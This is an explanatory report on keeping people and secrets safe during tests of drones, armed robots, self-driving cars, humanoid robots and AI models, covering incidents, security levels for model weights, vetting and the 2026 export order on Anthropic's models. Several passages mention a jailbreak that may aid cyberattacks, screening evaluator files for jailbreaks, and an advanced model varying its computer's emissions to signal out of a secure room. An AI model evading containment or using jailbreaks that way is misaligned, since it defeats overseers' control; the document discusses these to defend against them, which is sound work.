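Cutting the power stops a car but makes a multi-rotor drone fall. If a drone flying at 10 metres per second loses power 50 m up, and air resistance is negligible, it takes about 3.2 seconds to reach the ground and lands 32 m further on. If the pilot takes 2 seconds to react, the drone travels another 20 m before it starts to fall, so people need to be at least 52 m away in the direction of flight. A drone that stops responding to the pilot but keeps flying is worse, because with 20 minutes of battery left it could cover 12 km at the same speed.

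A net can contain small drones. The University of Michigan's M-Air, for example, is an outdoor enclosure with netting on the sides and top, so a drone that stops responding stays inside. People can watch from just outside if the net is strong enough and they stand farther back than it stretches. Anyone inside needs a shelter or has to leave.

The US rules for small drones, known as Part 107, give one person, the remote pilot in command, final authority over each open-air flight. Before take-off, the pilot must check the weather, the airspace and the location of people on the ground, confirm that the control link works, and brief everyone taking part on the hazards and emergency procedures. The pilot generally may not fly over anyone who is not taking part, unless that person is under a roof or in a stationary vehicle that gives reasonable protection. Observers can help the pilot watch the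 sky and the ground.

The rules do not specify who may approach a drone that has come down. A sensible procedure is for the pilot to switch off the motors from the controller and then send one person to disconnect the battery while everyone else stays back. A drone lying in long grass may still be executing its last command, and its propellers can restart without warning. A damaged lithium battery can also catch fire minutes after the crash.

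### Weapons ranges

When a robot carries a weapon, the danger extends as far as its ammunition can travel. The US Army calls this area the surface danger zone, which covers the ground and airspace that could contain projectiles, fragments and ricochets. A rifle bullet can travel more than 3 km, so the robot's stopping distance hardly affects the size of the zone.

The size of the danger zone depends heavily on the directions in which the gun can point. If the zone is modelled as a slice of a circle with a radius of 3 km, mechanical stops that hold the gun within a 30-degree arc limit the zone to about 2.4 square kilometres. If a fault could turn the gun in any direction, the zone is the whole circle, about 28 square kilometres, and the crew has no safe place near the robot. Limits in the aiming software do not justify the smaller zone if that software is under test.

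Army range rules divide responsibility between an officer in charge, who runs the exercise, and a range safety officer. The safety officer checks that the danger zone is clear and that guards, barriers and red flags are in place. The crew also needs permission from range control, the office that coordinates all the ranges on a base, since another unit may be moving through the same ground. The safety officer then gives the final clearance to fire. Anyone who sees something unsafe can call a ceasefire.

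A stopped robot may still have a loaded gun, so a test team needs one circuit that halts it and another that prevents it from firing. After a misfire, the crew has to keep the gun pointed down the range and wait, because the round may go off late. If any explosive rounds fail to detonate, ordnance disposal specialists have to deal with them, and engineers may have to leave a broken robot where it stands until the specialists finish.

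### When bystanders cannot be kept out

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car was driving itself, with one operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation in 2019.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 m away and travelling at about 44 mph (19.7 metres per second). Braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in 28 m. But the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded the record of her earlier movement each time the classification changed, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

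Uber's automated driving system identified the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in such cases, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and relied on the operator to take over. Uber had also disabled the car maker's automatic emergency braking whenever that system was driving. The operator had been looking down at a phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

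The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It said that Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators contributed, as did Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of such tests. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier.

Herzberg had not been briefed or escorted and had no reason to know that a test was under way. Because the test was on a public road, nobody could keep her out of the car's path, and her safety depended on the software under test and on one person's attention during a long, dull drive. On a closed course, a car that misclassified a pedestrian would have hit a dummy. Before public trials, a developer can test crossings with dummies, keep any independent braking system switched on, lower the speed and monitor the operator. Uber later returned to the road with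 two people in each car and a system that monitored the driver's attention. These measures reduce the chance of a missed hazard, but they do not limit who can step into the road.

### Humanoid races

Humanoid robots now run fast enough to test the strength of the barriers at public races. *Humanoid robots race past humans to set Beijing half-marathon record* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that human runners at the April 2026 race used a parallel track to avoid collisions. The winning robot finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, an average of about 7 metres per second. *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half-marathon* (ECNS, 2026) reports that this robot hit a barricade during the final sprint and fell, and staff had to help it up before it could finish.

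Staff who approach a fallen robot need to know that it has stopped. 世界新聞網's *北京機器人半馬開跑 曾有「選手」試跑時摔倒四分五裂* (2026), a report in the Chinese-language World Journal, describes a robot that tripped over a raised starting line during a practice run. Its program was still running, so its limbs kept thrashing on the ground until part of an arm flew off. The same report mentions robots that reached 10 metres per second in training and outran engineers in electric carts. An engineer following such a robot may end up too far behind for a wireless stop button to work.

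In August, robots at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing overshot the sprint track and ran into the wall behind it. The organisers put up a cushioned wall, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot Snaps In Half After Full-Speed Crash* (2026), but another robot hit the cushion and nearly broke in two. If a cushion compresses by half a metre, a robot hitting it at 10 metres per second decelerates at about ten times the acceleration of gravity. Such a wall protects people behind it better than it protects the robot. A longer run-off would help, but at the braking rate used earlier, a robot needs 25 metres to stop from that speed.

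Officials may also be too close to events that look stationary. NDTV's *Weightlifting Robot Loses Balance, Crashes Into Judges' Table* (2026) describes a video of a robot losing its balance during the weightlifting final and crashing into the judges' table.

### Humanoid shows

Spectators often stand much closer at shows in parks and shopping centres. On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial arts at an amusement park in the Urumqi Botanical Garden, in Xinjiang, kicked a boy in the abdomen. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* identifies the robot as probably a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, and treats the cause as unknown.

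The most detailed reports rely on a video and on the Chinese newspaper Dahe Daily, which quoted the boy's parent. *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片* (2026), from the Hong Kong news site 星岛头条, describes the robot punching and kicking as it advanced along a carpet among the children. The robot then turned and kicked a boy of about six, who doubled over. The parent said that the boy was all right but that the staff had not reacted. *中國兒童節驚魂！機器人武術表演「飛踢」 男童蜷縮倒地畫面曝光* (2026), from Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報), reports that the park's manager was controlling the robot and that there was no cordon and nobody keeping the crowd back. None of these reports gives the distance between the boy and the robot, but a G1 is about 1.3 m tall, so he must have been within about a metre for the kick to land.

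The Western Journal's *Chinese Clown Robot Nails Innocent Child* (2026) cites a February report by the technology site Futurism that a G1 had earlier fallen during another martial-arts show and given a man a bloody nose. This account is second-hand and does not say how far the man was from the robot or what type of barrier was used.

Chinese journalists have documented several other cases in more detail. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (中国新闻周刊 [China Newsweek], 2026) covers injuries in Xiangyang and Chengdu. *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (胡, 2026) describes a case in Linyi, and *机器人双节“上岗”成流量担当* (母, 2026) includes an interview with a woman injured in Hunan province.

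| Date | Place | Injury | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Science museum, Xiangyang | A kick knocked out four of a five-year-old girl's teeth | No barrier, cordon or attendant |
| February 2026 | Shopping centre, Chengdu | A robot left its planned path and knocked over an elderly spectator | No physical barrier |
| March 2026 | Shopping centre, Linyi | A robot's leg hit a boy who had crossed the safety line | Cordon and repeated warnings |
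| June 2026 | Amusement park, Urumqi | A kick to a boy's abdomen | No cordon or attendant |
| About September 2026 | Shopping centre, Hunan | A falling robot cut a woman's nose as she shielded her daughter | No hard barrier |

In the story that Mint republished, the humanoid makers said they knew of no serious injuries, which is hard to reconcile with the Xiangyang case. That case drew wide attention only in August 2026. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and made an error with the controls, and a museum official described the operator as still in training.

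The Linyi case is the most instructive for anyone planning a show, because children climbed over the cordon even though the organisers had put it up and staff were warning people. The rental company said the robot could not stop its routine in time once it had received the command.

As a rough estimate, suppose a 1.3 m tall robot drifts towards the audience at 1 m per second and the operator takes 2 seconds to notice and stop it. The robot travels 2 m and may then topple forward another 1.3 m, so the audience should be at least 3.3 m away. If the operator has to wait 10 seconds for the routine to end, the distance rises to 11.3 m, which is more than many shopping centres can spare. A solid barrier that the robot cannot push over or topple across makes the operator's reaction time much less important. It also keeps children out, which tape failed to do in Linyi.

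Operators need no licence, and a former robot renter told 胡 that some people learn the controls in an hour or two. An amusement park manager told 中国新闻周刊 that operators usually keep the robot on a stage, or behind tape with an attendant, but that this depends entirely on each operator's discipline. When 母 visited shopping centres and tourist sites in autumn 2026, some had fixed fences, some had only tape, and a few relied on staff telling people to stay back.

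### Rules for shows since 2026

Beijing's economic development zone, known as E-Town, started a trial permit scheme for robot shows in August 2026. The zone's administration (北京经开区, 2026) admitted three companies with seven robots and 14 safety officers, and matches each robot to named officers. Its staff can follow a robot's position, watch live video and receive automatic warnings. Fixed venues will have electronic fences to keep robots inside the performance area (吴 and 李, 2026, *全国首个，具身机器人演出“试错空间”落地北京经开区*). Companies must register every show in advance and submit its plan and content for review (韩, 岳 and colleagues, 2026, *北京经开区创新举措助力机器人表演规范化*).

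The scheme assigns someone to watch the robot at each show, which apparently no one was assigned to do at the Xiangyang and Urumqi shows. However, an electronic fence is weaker than a physical one because it works only while the robot's positioning and stopping systems work, and it does not stop a child from walking in. None of the three accounts mentions a minimum distance for spectators.

China's first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027. They recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, according to *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), a Beijing Daily interview with a standards specialist who helped draft them. In the calculation above, that would cut the drift before the robot stops from 2 m to 1 m. But the recommendation covers walking speed, and a robot standing still can kick someone within reach.

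On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports provisions on emotional dependence, privacy and accountability, but none on viewing distances.

Zhou Di, an engineer on a national panel of technology experts, proposed more specific rules to Hu. Shows with kicks or swinging arms would need hard barriers and a set viewing distance. The robots would need limits on force and range of movement, and a trained operator would keep an emergency stop within reach. Zhou said many shows leave off the force and movement limits because they make the performance less impressive.

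## Secure rooms and vetted evaluators for AI models

A developer who tests an AI model in a locked room mainly wants to keep information from getting out, and so controls who enters and what they bring in and take out. The strictest rules come from rooms built for government secrets, and security specialists have begun to adapt these rules for AI companies. In June 2026, the US government restricted access to two of Anthropic's models by nationality, and Anthropic took both offline worldwide.

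### What the room protects

The developer must protect the model's weights and any reduced-safeguard model, which is a version with refusals or filters removed. The evaluators must protect their secret test questions, and both must protect dangerous outputs from the test, such as working instructions for a cyberattack.

An outside thief breaks in through the network or the door. An insider misuses legitimate access. A careless visitor may talk about what they saw or carry in a phone that someone else has hacked.

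| Protected item | Main threats | Useful controls |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Outside thief; insider who can copy files | Limits on copying; few people with access |
| Reduced-safeguard model | Insider who uses it for an attack; thief with a tester's password | Personal accounts, full logs, access that ends with the test |
| Dangerous outputs | Insider who keeps notes; visitor who reads a screen | Phone ban, screens that face away from the door, locked storage |
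| Secret test questions | Tester or visitor who repeats them; insider who passes them to the training team | Few readers; storage that the developer cannot open |

The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, according to the American research organisation RAND (2024). A thief with a portable drive that writes 1 gigabyte per second could copy 1 terabyte in about 17 minutes. Over a connection limited to 100 kilobytes per second, copying the same amount would take about 116 days, which gives the security team time to notice.

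Test questions are much smaller than model weights. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a chemistry test of 600 questions that the company Scale AI developed with the US government and kept away from models. At 50 words each, the questions would take up about 180 kilobytes and cross the same slow connection in two seconds. A slow connection therefore protects the weights well but does very little to protect the questions.

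RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of the methods behind a model. A careless visitor is a serious risk to the secrecy of these methods, but is unlikely to take a terabyte of model weights by accident.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND drew up its security levels in 2024 to give AI companies and governments a common scale. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Many involve hacking, but the list also includes bribery, extortion, an armed break-in and getting an accomplice hired. With the experts' help, the researchers estimated how feasible each method was for five groups of attackers, from hobbyists to the most capable states. Each level describes the security needed to withstand one of those groups and includes the measures of the levels below it.

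| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of physical and personnel measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | An ordinary cloud data centre; basic security training |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attempts | Guards; restricted and logged visits |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Sweeps for intruders and hidden devices; several people's approval for sensitive access |
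| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | No personal devices near the weights; occasional tests of employees' integrity |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters; rigorous device inspections |

RAND first accounts for insiders at SL3. It calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2, so a developer at that level who invites outside testers is relying heavily on their honesty. Strong attackers will probably get through some of the defences, so RAND recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Extra spending on one kind of defence does not make up for a gap in another, because a bribed technician can still steal the model weights from a company with excellent network security.

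Some of the experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A smaller group is less likely to include someone who would steal the weights. As a rough illustration, if one in 1,000 people who pass vetting would steal them given the chance, a group of 20 has about a 2 per cent chance of including such a person (1 − 0.999²⁰), and a group of 500 has about a 39 per cent chance.

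RAND suggests easing this conflict with a software interface that lets people use the weights but not copy them. This is enough for most evaluators, because they study the model's answers and actions. Those who want to retrain the model or examine its inner workings need deeper access and so pose a greater risk.

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. Companies do not publish their levels, so the estimate is an informed guess. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, predicts that on the present course companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

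### From SCIFs to AI laboratories

US officials read and discuss some of their most sensitive intelligence in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room built and accredited for classified work. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) adapted the SCIF rules for AI companies in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project with contributors from AI laboratories, government and data centre companies. They plan for an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The early draft, version 0.1, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings.

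Thiergart and colleagues divide a site into Red Zones, where people and computers can reach protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to that information. For example, an outside chemist might come to a Red Zone to test whether a model gives useful help with nerve agents.

The chemist first passes a perimeter fence, a reception desk and a controlled corridor, each of which gives guards a chance to spot an intruder early. Phones and smartwatches stay outside because the draft permits no wireless devices in the zone. The chemist then enters a mantrap, a small space between two doors that cannot both be open. A borrowed badge is not enough to get through, because the chemist must prove their identity in more than one way while sensors check that nobody has slipped in behind them.

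The zone's walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous, soundproofed barrier, normally without windows. The computers have only wired connections and no link to outside networks. At least two people with the highest level of vetting must be present at all times. If the chemist lacks that level, one of them must escort the chemist and log the chemist's actions throughout the visit.

Sensors also protect the room when it is empty, covering every entrance and detecting movement inside. Under the SCIF rules that the draft adopts, guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if all protected material, such as drives, is locked in approved safes, or within 5 minutes if any of it is in the open.

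### Storage media and stray signals

The chemist's test questions also have to enter the zone. Thiergart and colleagues require software to check all outside data in a separate staging area for hostile content, including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's refusals. Evaluators may have brought jailbreaks on purpose for a safety test, so human reviewers have to decide what to do with the flagged files. If the reviewers work for the developer, they may see the secret questions before the test. An independent reviewer could instead check the files and give the developer only the result.

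The weights are stored in an inner system called a Weight Enclave, which physically limits how fast data can leave. Larger transfers require encrypted drives, so these drives become some of the most sensitive objects in the building. A test team could number every drive, require two signatures to remove one, and destroy those it no longer needs. The team should also inspect cables. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

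Computers also leak faint radio signals as they work, and a well-equipped spy nearby may be able to reconstruct some of the data. The countermeasures, known as TEMPEST, include metal shielding around the room and filtered power lines. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues add shielded cabinets for the computers that process the most sensitive models. The cabinets must weaken signals by 100 decibels, cutting their power by a factor of 10 billion. They are also meant to guard against an advanced model, which might vary its computer's emissions to send messages out. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, found that data centre standards rarely recommend adequate controls on such signals outside classified settings.

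Shielding a room is worth the cost only once the easier routes of attack are closed. A laboratory that lets visitors keep their phones would gain far more from lockers to store them in during the visit.

### What the draft standard leaves open

A government official accredits a SCIF, but under the SL5 draft the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the room. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance. The officer works for a company that has paid for the room and wants to use it. The racing teams had a similar conflict of interest because they wanted to keep driving, and DARPA took control of their emergency stops away from them. An outside inspector would have less reason to overlook a gap in the shielding, but would also need vetting.

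The draft does not settle whether a Weight Enclave needs its own cabinet, room or building, how much shielding the cabinets need, or how slow the outgoing connection must be. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether encryption can protect a long-distance connection between sites from the most capable states.

### Vetting and two-person rules

A clearance records a judgement that someone can be trusted with secrets of a certain kind. Need to know is a separate requirement that the person's task calls for a particular secret. A chemist with an excellent record may still have no reason to see the weights or another team's results on hacking. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) recommended that companies set tiers of access to their own most advanced systems, based on necessity and possibly on security clearance.

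Thiergart and colleagues sort jobs into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access to custody of the weights. Everyone completes a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. At the top two levels, interviewers also question applicants and their referees. Obligations also increase with the level. Staff at the third level must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, those at the fourth must give notice of travel, and those at the fifth must accept restrictions that continue after they leave.

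Someone who passes the checks may later run into debt or fall out with their employer. The company therefore repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. It also repeats them when someone moves to a more sensitive job or monitoring reveals a concern. Monitoring ranges from periodic criminal record checks and account audits to close observation of everything a person does on the most sensitive systems.

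Two people must approve critical operations on the weights, and at least one of them must have the highest level of vetting. If one vetted person in 1,000 is dishonest and pairs are picked at random, the chance that both people are dishonest is about one in a million. Accomplices can raise those odds by asking for the same shift, which is why the NIST guidance that the draft builds on suggests rotating the pairs. The rule also adds little protection if the second person approves requests without reading them.

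When warning signs appear, the security team can suspend a person's access while it investigates. An effective suspension covers the person's badge, accounts, encryption keys and any drives they hold, preferably all at once. The same applies when an outside tester's project ends, because a thief could use a forgotten account to reach a model with reduced safeguards.

Monitoring can also harm honest employees. The NIST guidance notes that disgruntlement and conflicts with colleagues often precede some insider crimes, and that searching personnel records for these signs raises privacy concerns. An employee who keeps complaining about safety, as Robert Gruendel says he did at Figure AI, could look much like a disgruntled one. A company therefore needs someone outside the employee's chain of command to review a suspension.

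Private companies cannot search government intelligence files, and some privacy laws limit what they may collect. Thiergart and colleagues name California and Illinois as states where monitoring may be difficult. Companies also have no agreed way to run an equivalent check on people from other countries. Thiergart and colleagues conclude that private vetting may be too weak against the most capable nation-states and that companies may need government help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that US agencies develop the screening, possibly with exceptions to employment law, and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent.

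### How outside evaluators get in

An outside evaluator can test a model through a remote account, in the developer's secure room, or in a room the evaluator controls. A remote account is the cheapest option and suits most tests, but the developer can usually record every prompt, including any questions the evaluator wants to keep secret. In the developer's room, the developer controls who enters and what equipment is used. In its own room, the evaluator can keep its questions private, but it needs either a secure connection to the developer's computers or a copy of the weights, which gives thieves a second place to steal them from.

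Before the developer grants access, it normally agrees with the evaluator on which model version the evaluator will test, who will do the testing, what they may publish and when access will end. The developer then vets the testers and gives each a personal account. A shared password would make the logs almost useless, since nobody could tell which tester had made each request.

The SL5 draft would treat most outside evaluators as visitors. Anyone without the highest level of vetting would need a constant escort, normally an employee of the company whose model is being tested. This protects the model's weights, but evaluators may hesitate to ask questions that could embarrass the developer while its employee is watching. The company could vet evaluators to the highest level, but then it would be deciding which of its own examiners to trust. A vetting body outside the company would avoid this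 problem.

Access also depends on the developer's goodwill. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that, without uniform rules, evaluators face an unequal balance of power and possible conflicts of interest. A developer that dislikes an evaluator's methods can choose a different evaluator.

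Government evaluators can also be denied access to a model, however well they are vetted. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before the model launched in 2026, but that September it received no early access to another Anthropic model, Mythos 5.1. Its director wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to withhold later models from the institute until US authorities had tested them.

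### Testing by the US government

The main US government evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit within NIST. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

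Developers often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals do not hide what the models can do. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where evaluators can compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons or hacking that they could not safely enter on a developer's ordinary computers. But the developer's engineers may lack the clearance to read the results, and so may not learn exactly what to fix.

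CAISI draws on experts from other government agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group concerned with AI and national security. These experts can take part in tests. A nuclear weapons specialist, for example, may already have the clearance and knowledge required for a test, whereas a newly hired AI researcher could wait months for a clearance.

In the year since the agreements, the government has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), it has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally. Critics fear political pressure on the findings,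 while others hope the connection will bring more money and influence. Outsiders can't easily judge which is happening while the results stay private.

In August 2026, the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Because participation is voluntary, government evaluators still need the developer's consent for access.

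Stationing government evaluators permanently inside AI companies, as some have proposed, would reduce that dependence. Resident evaluators could see a model during training and wouldn't have to negotiate each visit. But they would add to the number of people with sensitive access, and after years in the same offices they might come to see problems as the company does. Rotating them would make this less likely but would give sensitive access to even more people. Nevo instead proposes that the government own highly secure data centres, run them with private partners and admit only vetted people who are needed for their operation.

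### The June 2026 order

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two new Anthropic models, the publicly available Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. An Amazon researcher had reported a jailbreak in Fable 5 that might help people carry out cyberattacks, and Amazon's chief executive had passed the report to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

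Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. The models came back in stages:

- **12 June:** The order reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm Eastern time and took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, Americans included.
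- **26 June:** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5. The permission extended to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own.
- **30 June:** The department lifted the controls on both models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments.
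- **1 July:** Anthropic restored access, as it recorded in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, already known weaknesses, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a method that worked broadly. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this account. The government gave its evidence to the company only verbally, so outsiders cannot weigh the two sides properly.

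Even if the jailbreak was serious, restricting access by nationality was a poor way to address the danger. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, and the order left Americans with access. The order also barred some of the Anthropic employees who might have fixed the fault. The later permission for trusted organisations dealt with both problems better, because it gave people access through organisations that could supervise them.

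### Why access inside the country can count as an export

Export law covers knowledge as well as goods. An engineer who studies a secret design in California can later rebuild it abroad without carrying anything across the border. US rules therefore treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country of nationality, known as a deemed export. *What is a deemed export?*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), says the rule does not apply to permanent residents or to people with certain protected status.

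This exemption makes it unclear exactly whom the June order covered. Anthropic wrote of "foreign nationals", a phrase that normally includes permanent residents. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a reprint of an article by Khawam and Schnabel (2026), describes the letter as applying to "foreign persons", a term that excludes permanent residents under the usual rule. The difference could determine whether a French researcher with a green card may enter the test room.

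Applying the rule to a model is also legally uncertain. *15 C.F.R. § 734.13*, the regulation that defines an export, covers the release of "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the United States, but excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, while the weights and source code stay on the company's servers. According to Reddie, it is debated whether existing law lets the government treat such access as an export.

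The government has a stronger argument for requiring a licence when the model's answer itself contains controlled information. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* gives the example of a pre-release test on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which could release such information to whoever runs it. A foreign chemist who tests a reduced-safeguard model might need a licence because of what the model writes, even if the model itself is not controlled. The organiser cannot know beforehand what the model will write, so the cautious course is to settle the licence before the test, on the assumption that the model may produce controlled information.

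### Nationality rules and individual vetting

A nationality rule is quick to apply to a small group. A test organiser can inspect 20 testers' passports in an afternoon, whereas Anthropic could not check all its users. Supporters can also argue that a foreign government has more power over its own citizens, for example by threatening their relatives, and that a US company may be unable to check someone's record abroad. The SL5 draft has no agreed check for non-US citizens, which supports this last point.

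But citizens can be bribed and extorted too. A ban also excludes people the developer needs, and a ban on all foreigners treats a Canadian specialist like an employee of a hostile intelligence service. Khawam and Schnabel argue that vetting based on individual risk would let US laboratories keep recruiting the world's best researchers while protecting national security, and they want the government to publish a clear framework. A week before the order, a presidential memorandum had listed help with personnel vetting among the ways agencies could assist AI companies.

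The choice depends largely on how well vetting works. Suppose a company has 700 American employees and 300 foreign ones, and that one American in 1,000 would steal secrets, compared with three foreigners in 1,000 because of pressure from abroad. The company can expect 0.7 thieves among the Americans and 0.9 among the foreigners, or 1.6 in all.

| Policy | Expected thieves removed | Honest people excluded |
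|---|---|---|
| Exclude all foreign employees | 0.9 | About 299 |
| Vet everyone; checks catch half of thieves and wrongly reject 2% of honest people | 0.8 | About 20 |
| Vet everyone; checks catch a tenth of thieves and wrongly reject 2% of honest people | 0.16 | About 20 |

If vetting catches half the thieves, it removes nearly as many as the ban and excludes far fewer honest people. If vetting catches only a tenth, the ban removes over five times as many, though at least 0.7 thieves remain under either policy. Nobody has published reliable figures for AI companies, so both sides are partly guessing. Two-person rules and limits on copying are useful under any of these policies because they also restrain people the checks miss.

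Access rules can also combine nationality with individual vetting. Under ordinary deemed-export rules, nationality helps determine whether someone needs a licence, and officials can then review that person's case. The June order required a licence for every foreign person and took effect immediately, so nobody had time to apply before losing access.

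## How isolation changes what a test can show

Isolating a test from people and outside connections affects its validity, which is how far the result supports a conclusion about real use. Running a robot arm for a week in an empty cell shows that it can work there, but the buyer usually wants to know how it will behave on a shop floor where people walk past and move things around.

### What isolation improves

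Suppose a team compares two controllers for the same arm, testing the first in the morning and the second in the afternoon. If afternoon sun on the camera cuts the success rate by 10 percentage points, the second controller looks worse even when it is slightly better. Closing the blinds fixes this, and locking the door stops a colleague from moving the parts between trials.

Stable conditions also let testers change one thing at a time. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test in which a robot has to move a desk lamp that stands near a glass pitcher. The tester keeps the request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher the same, but varies whether the lamp's cord loops through the pitcher's handle. A robot that moves the lamp the same way in both cases has overlooked the cord. In someone's living room, so much else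 would differ between trials that a few attempts would prove little.

Isolating the test questions for an AI model keeps them out of its training data. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote roughly 1,200 new school arithmetic problems to match a well-known public set. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorised the old ones. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop.

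Even a partial leak can distort a score. Suppose a model can answer 60 per cent of a 600-question test, and 100 of the questions leak into its training data. If it answers all 100 correctly and 60 per cent of the other 500, it scores 400 out of 600, or 67 per cent. Someone who sees only the score may mistake the extra 7 points for progress.

Keeping the questions secret also prevents anyone outside the test team from finding errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong for 30 of the 600 questions, a perfect model scores 95 per cent. Questions lose their secrecy with use, because a developer that hosts the test can usually record them. The evaluators then have to write new ones, which may be harder or easier than the old. They can publish the retired questions so that outsiders can judge their quality, and include a few of the same unexposed questions in both versions to compare the difficulty.

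### Robots tested without people

If nobody is allowed near a robot during its evaluation, the evaluators never see it fail around people. The following numbers are invented, but they show how much this can matter. A robot has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in each hour that it works alone, and a 2 per cent chance in each hour that it works near people. In real use, it spends 40 per cent of its working time near people. Its average failure rate is then:

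0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 2% = 0.86% per hour

An evaluation in an empty hall would measure a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, or one failure in 1,000 hours. The buyer would expect that rate but get between eight and nine failures in 1,000 hours, almost all of them while someone was nearby.

Even after 10,000 hours of isolated testing, the team would know the 0.1 per cent figure quite accurately but have no information about the 2 per cent figure. Testing near people would provide some, but the team would need about 150 hours of it to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

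The result also depends on how the buyer uses the robot. If the robot spent 10 per cent of its time near people, the average would be 0.29 per cent. Evaluators should therefore report the rates separately, so that each buyer can weight them by the time its own robot will spend near people and away from them.

A robot may fail more often near people because they block its cameras, move the parts it is working with or step into its path. But people can also improve its results by handing back a part it dropped or clearing its way. An isolated test removes this help as well as the interference, so it can make a robot look worse than it would in use.

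### Dummies, real people and simulations

Car safety offers some evidence on how well tests with dummies predict results with real people. In 2022, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without automatic emergency braking that detects pedestrians. The cars with it had 27 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrians, but she found no benefit on dark roads without street lights.

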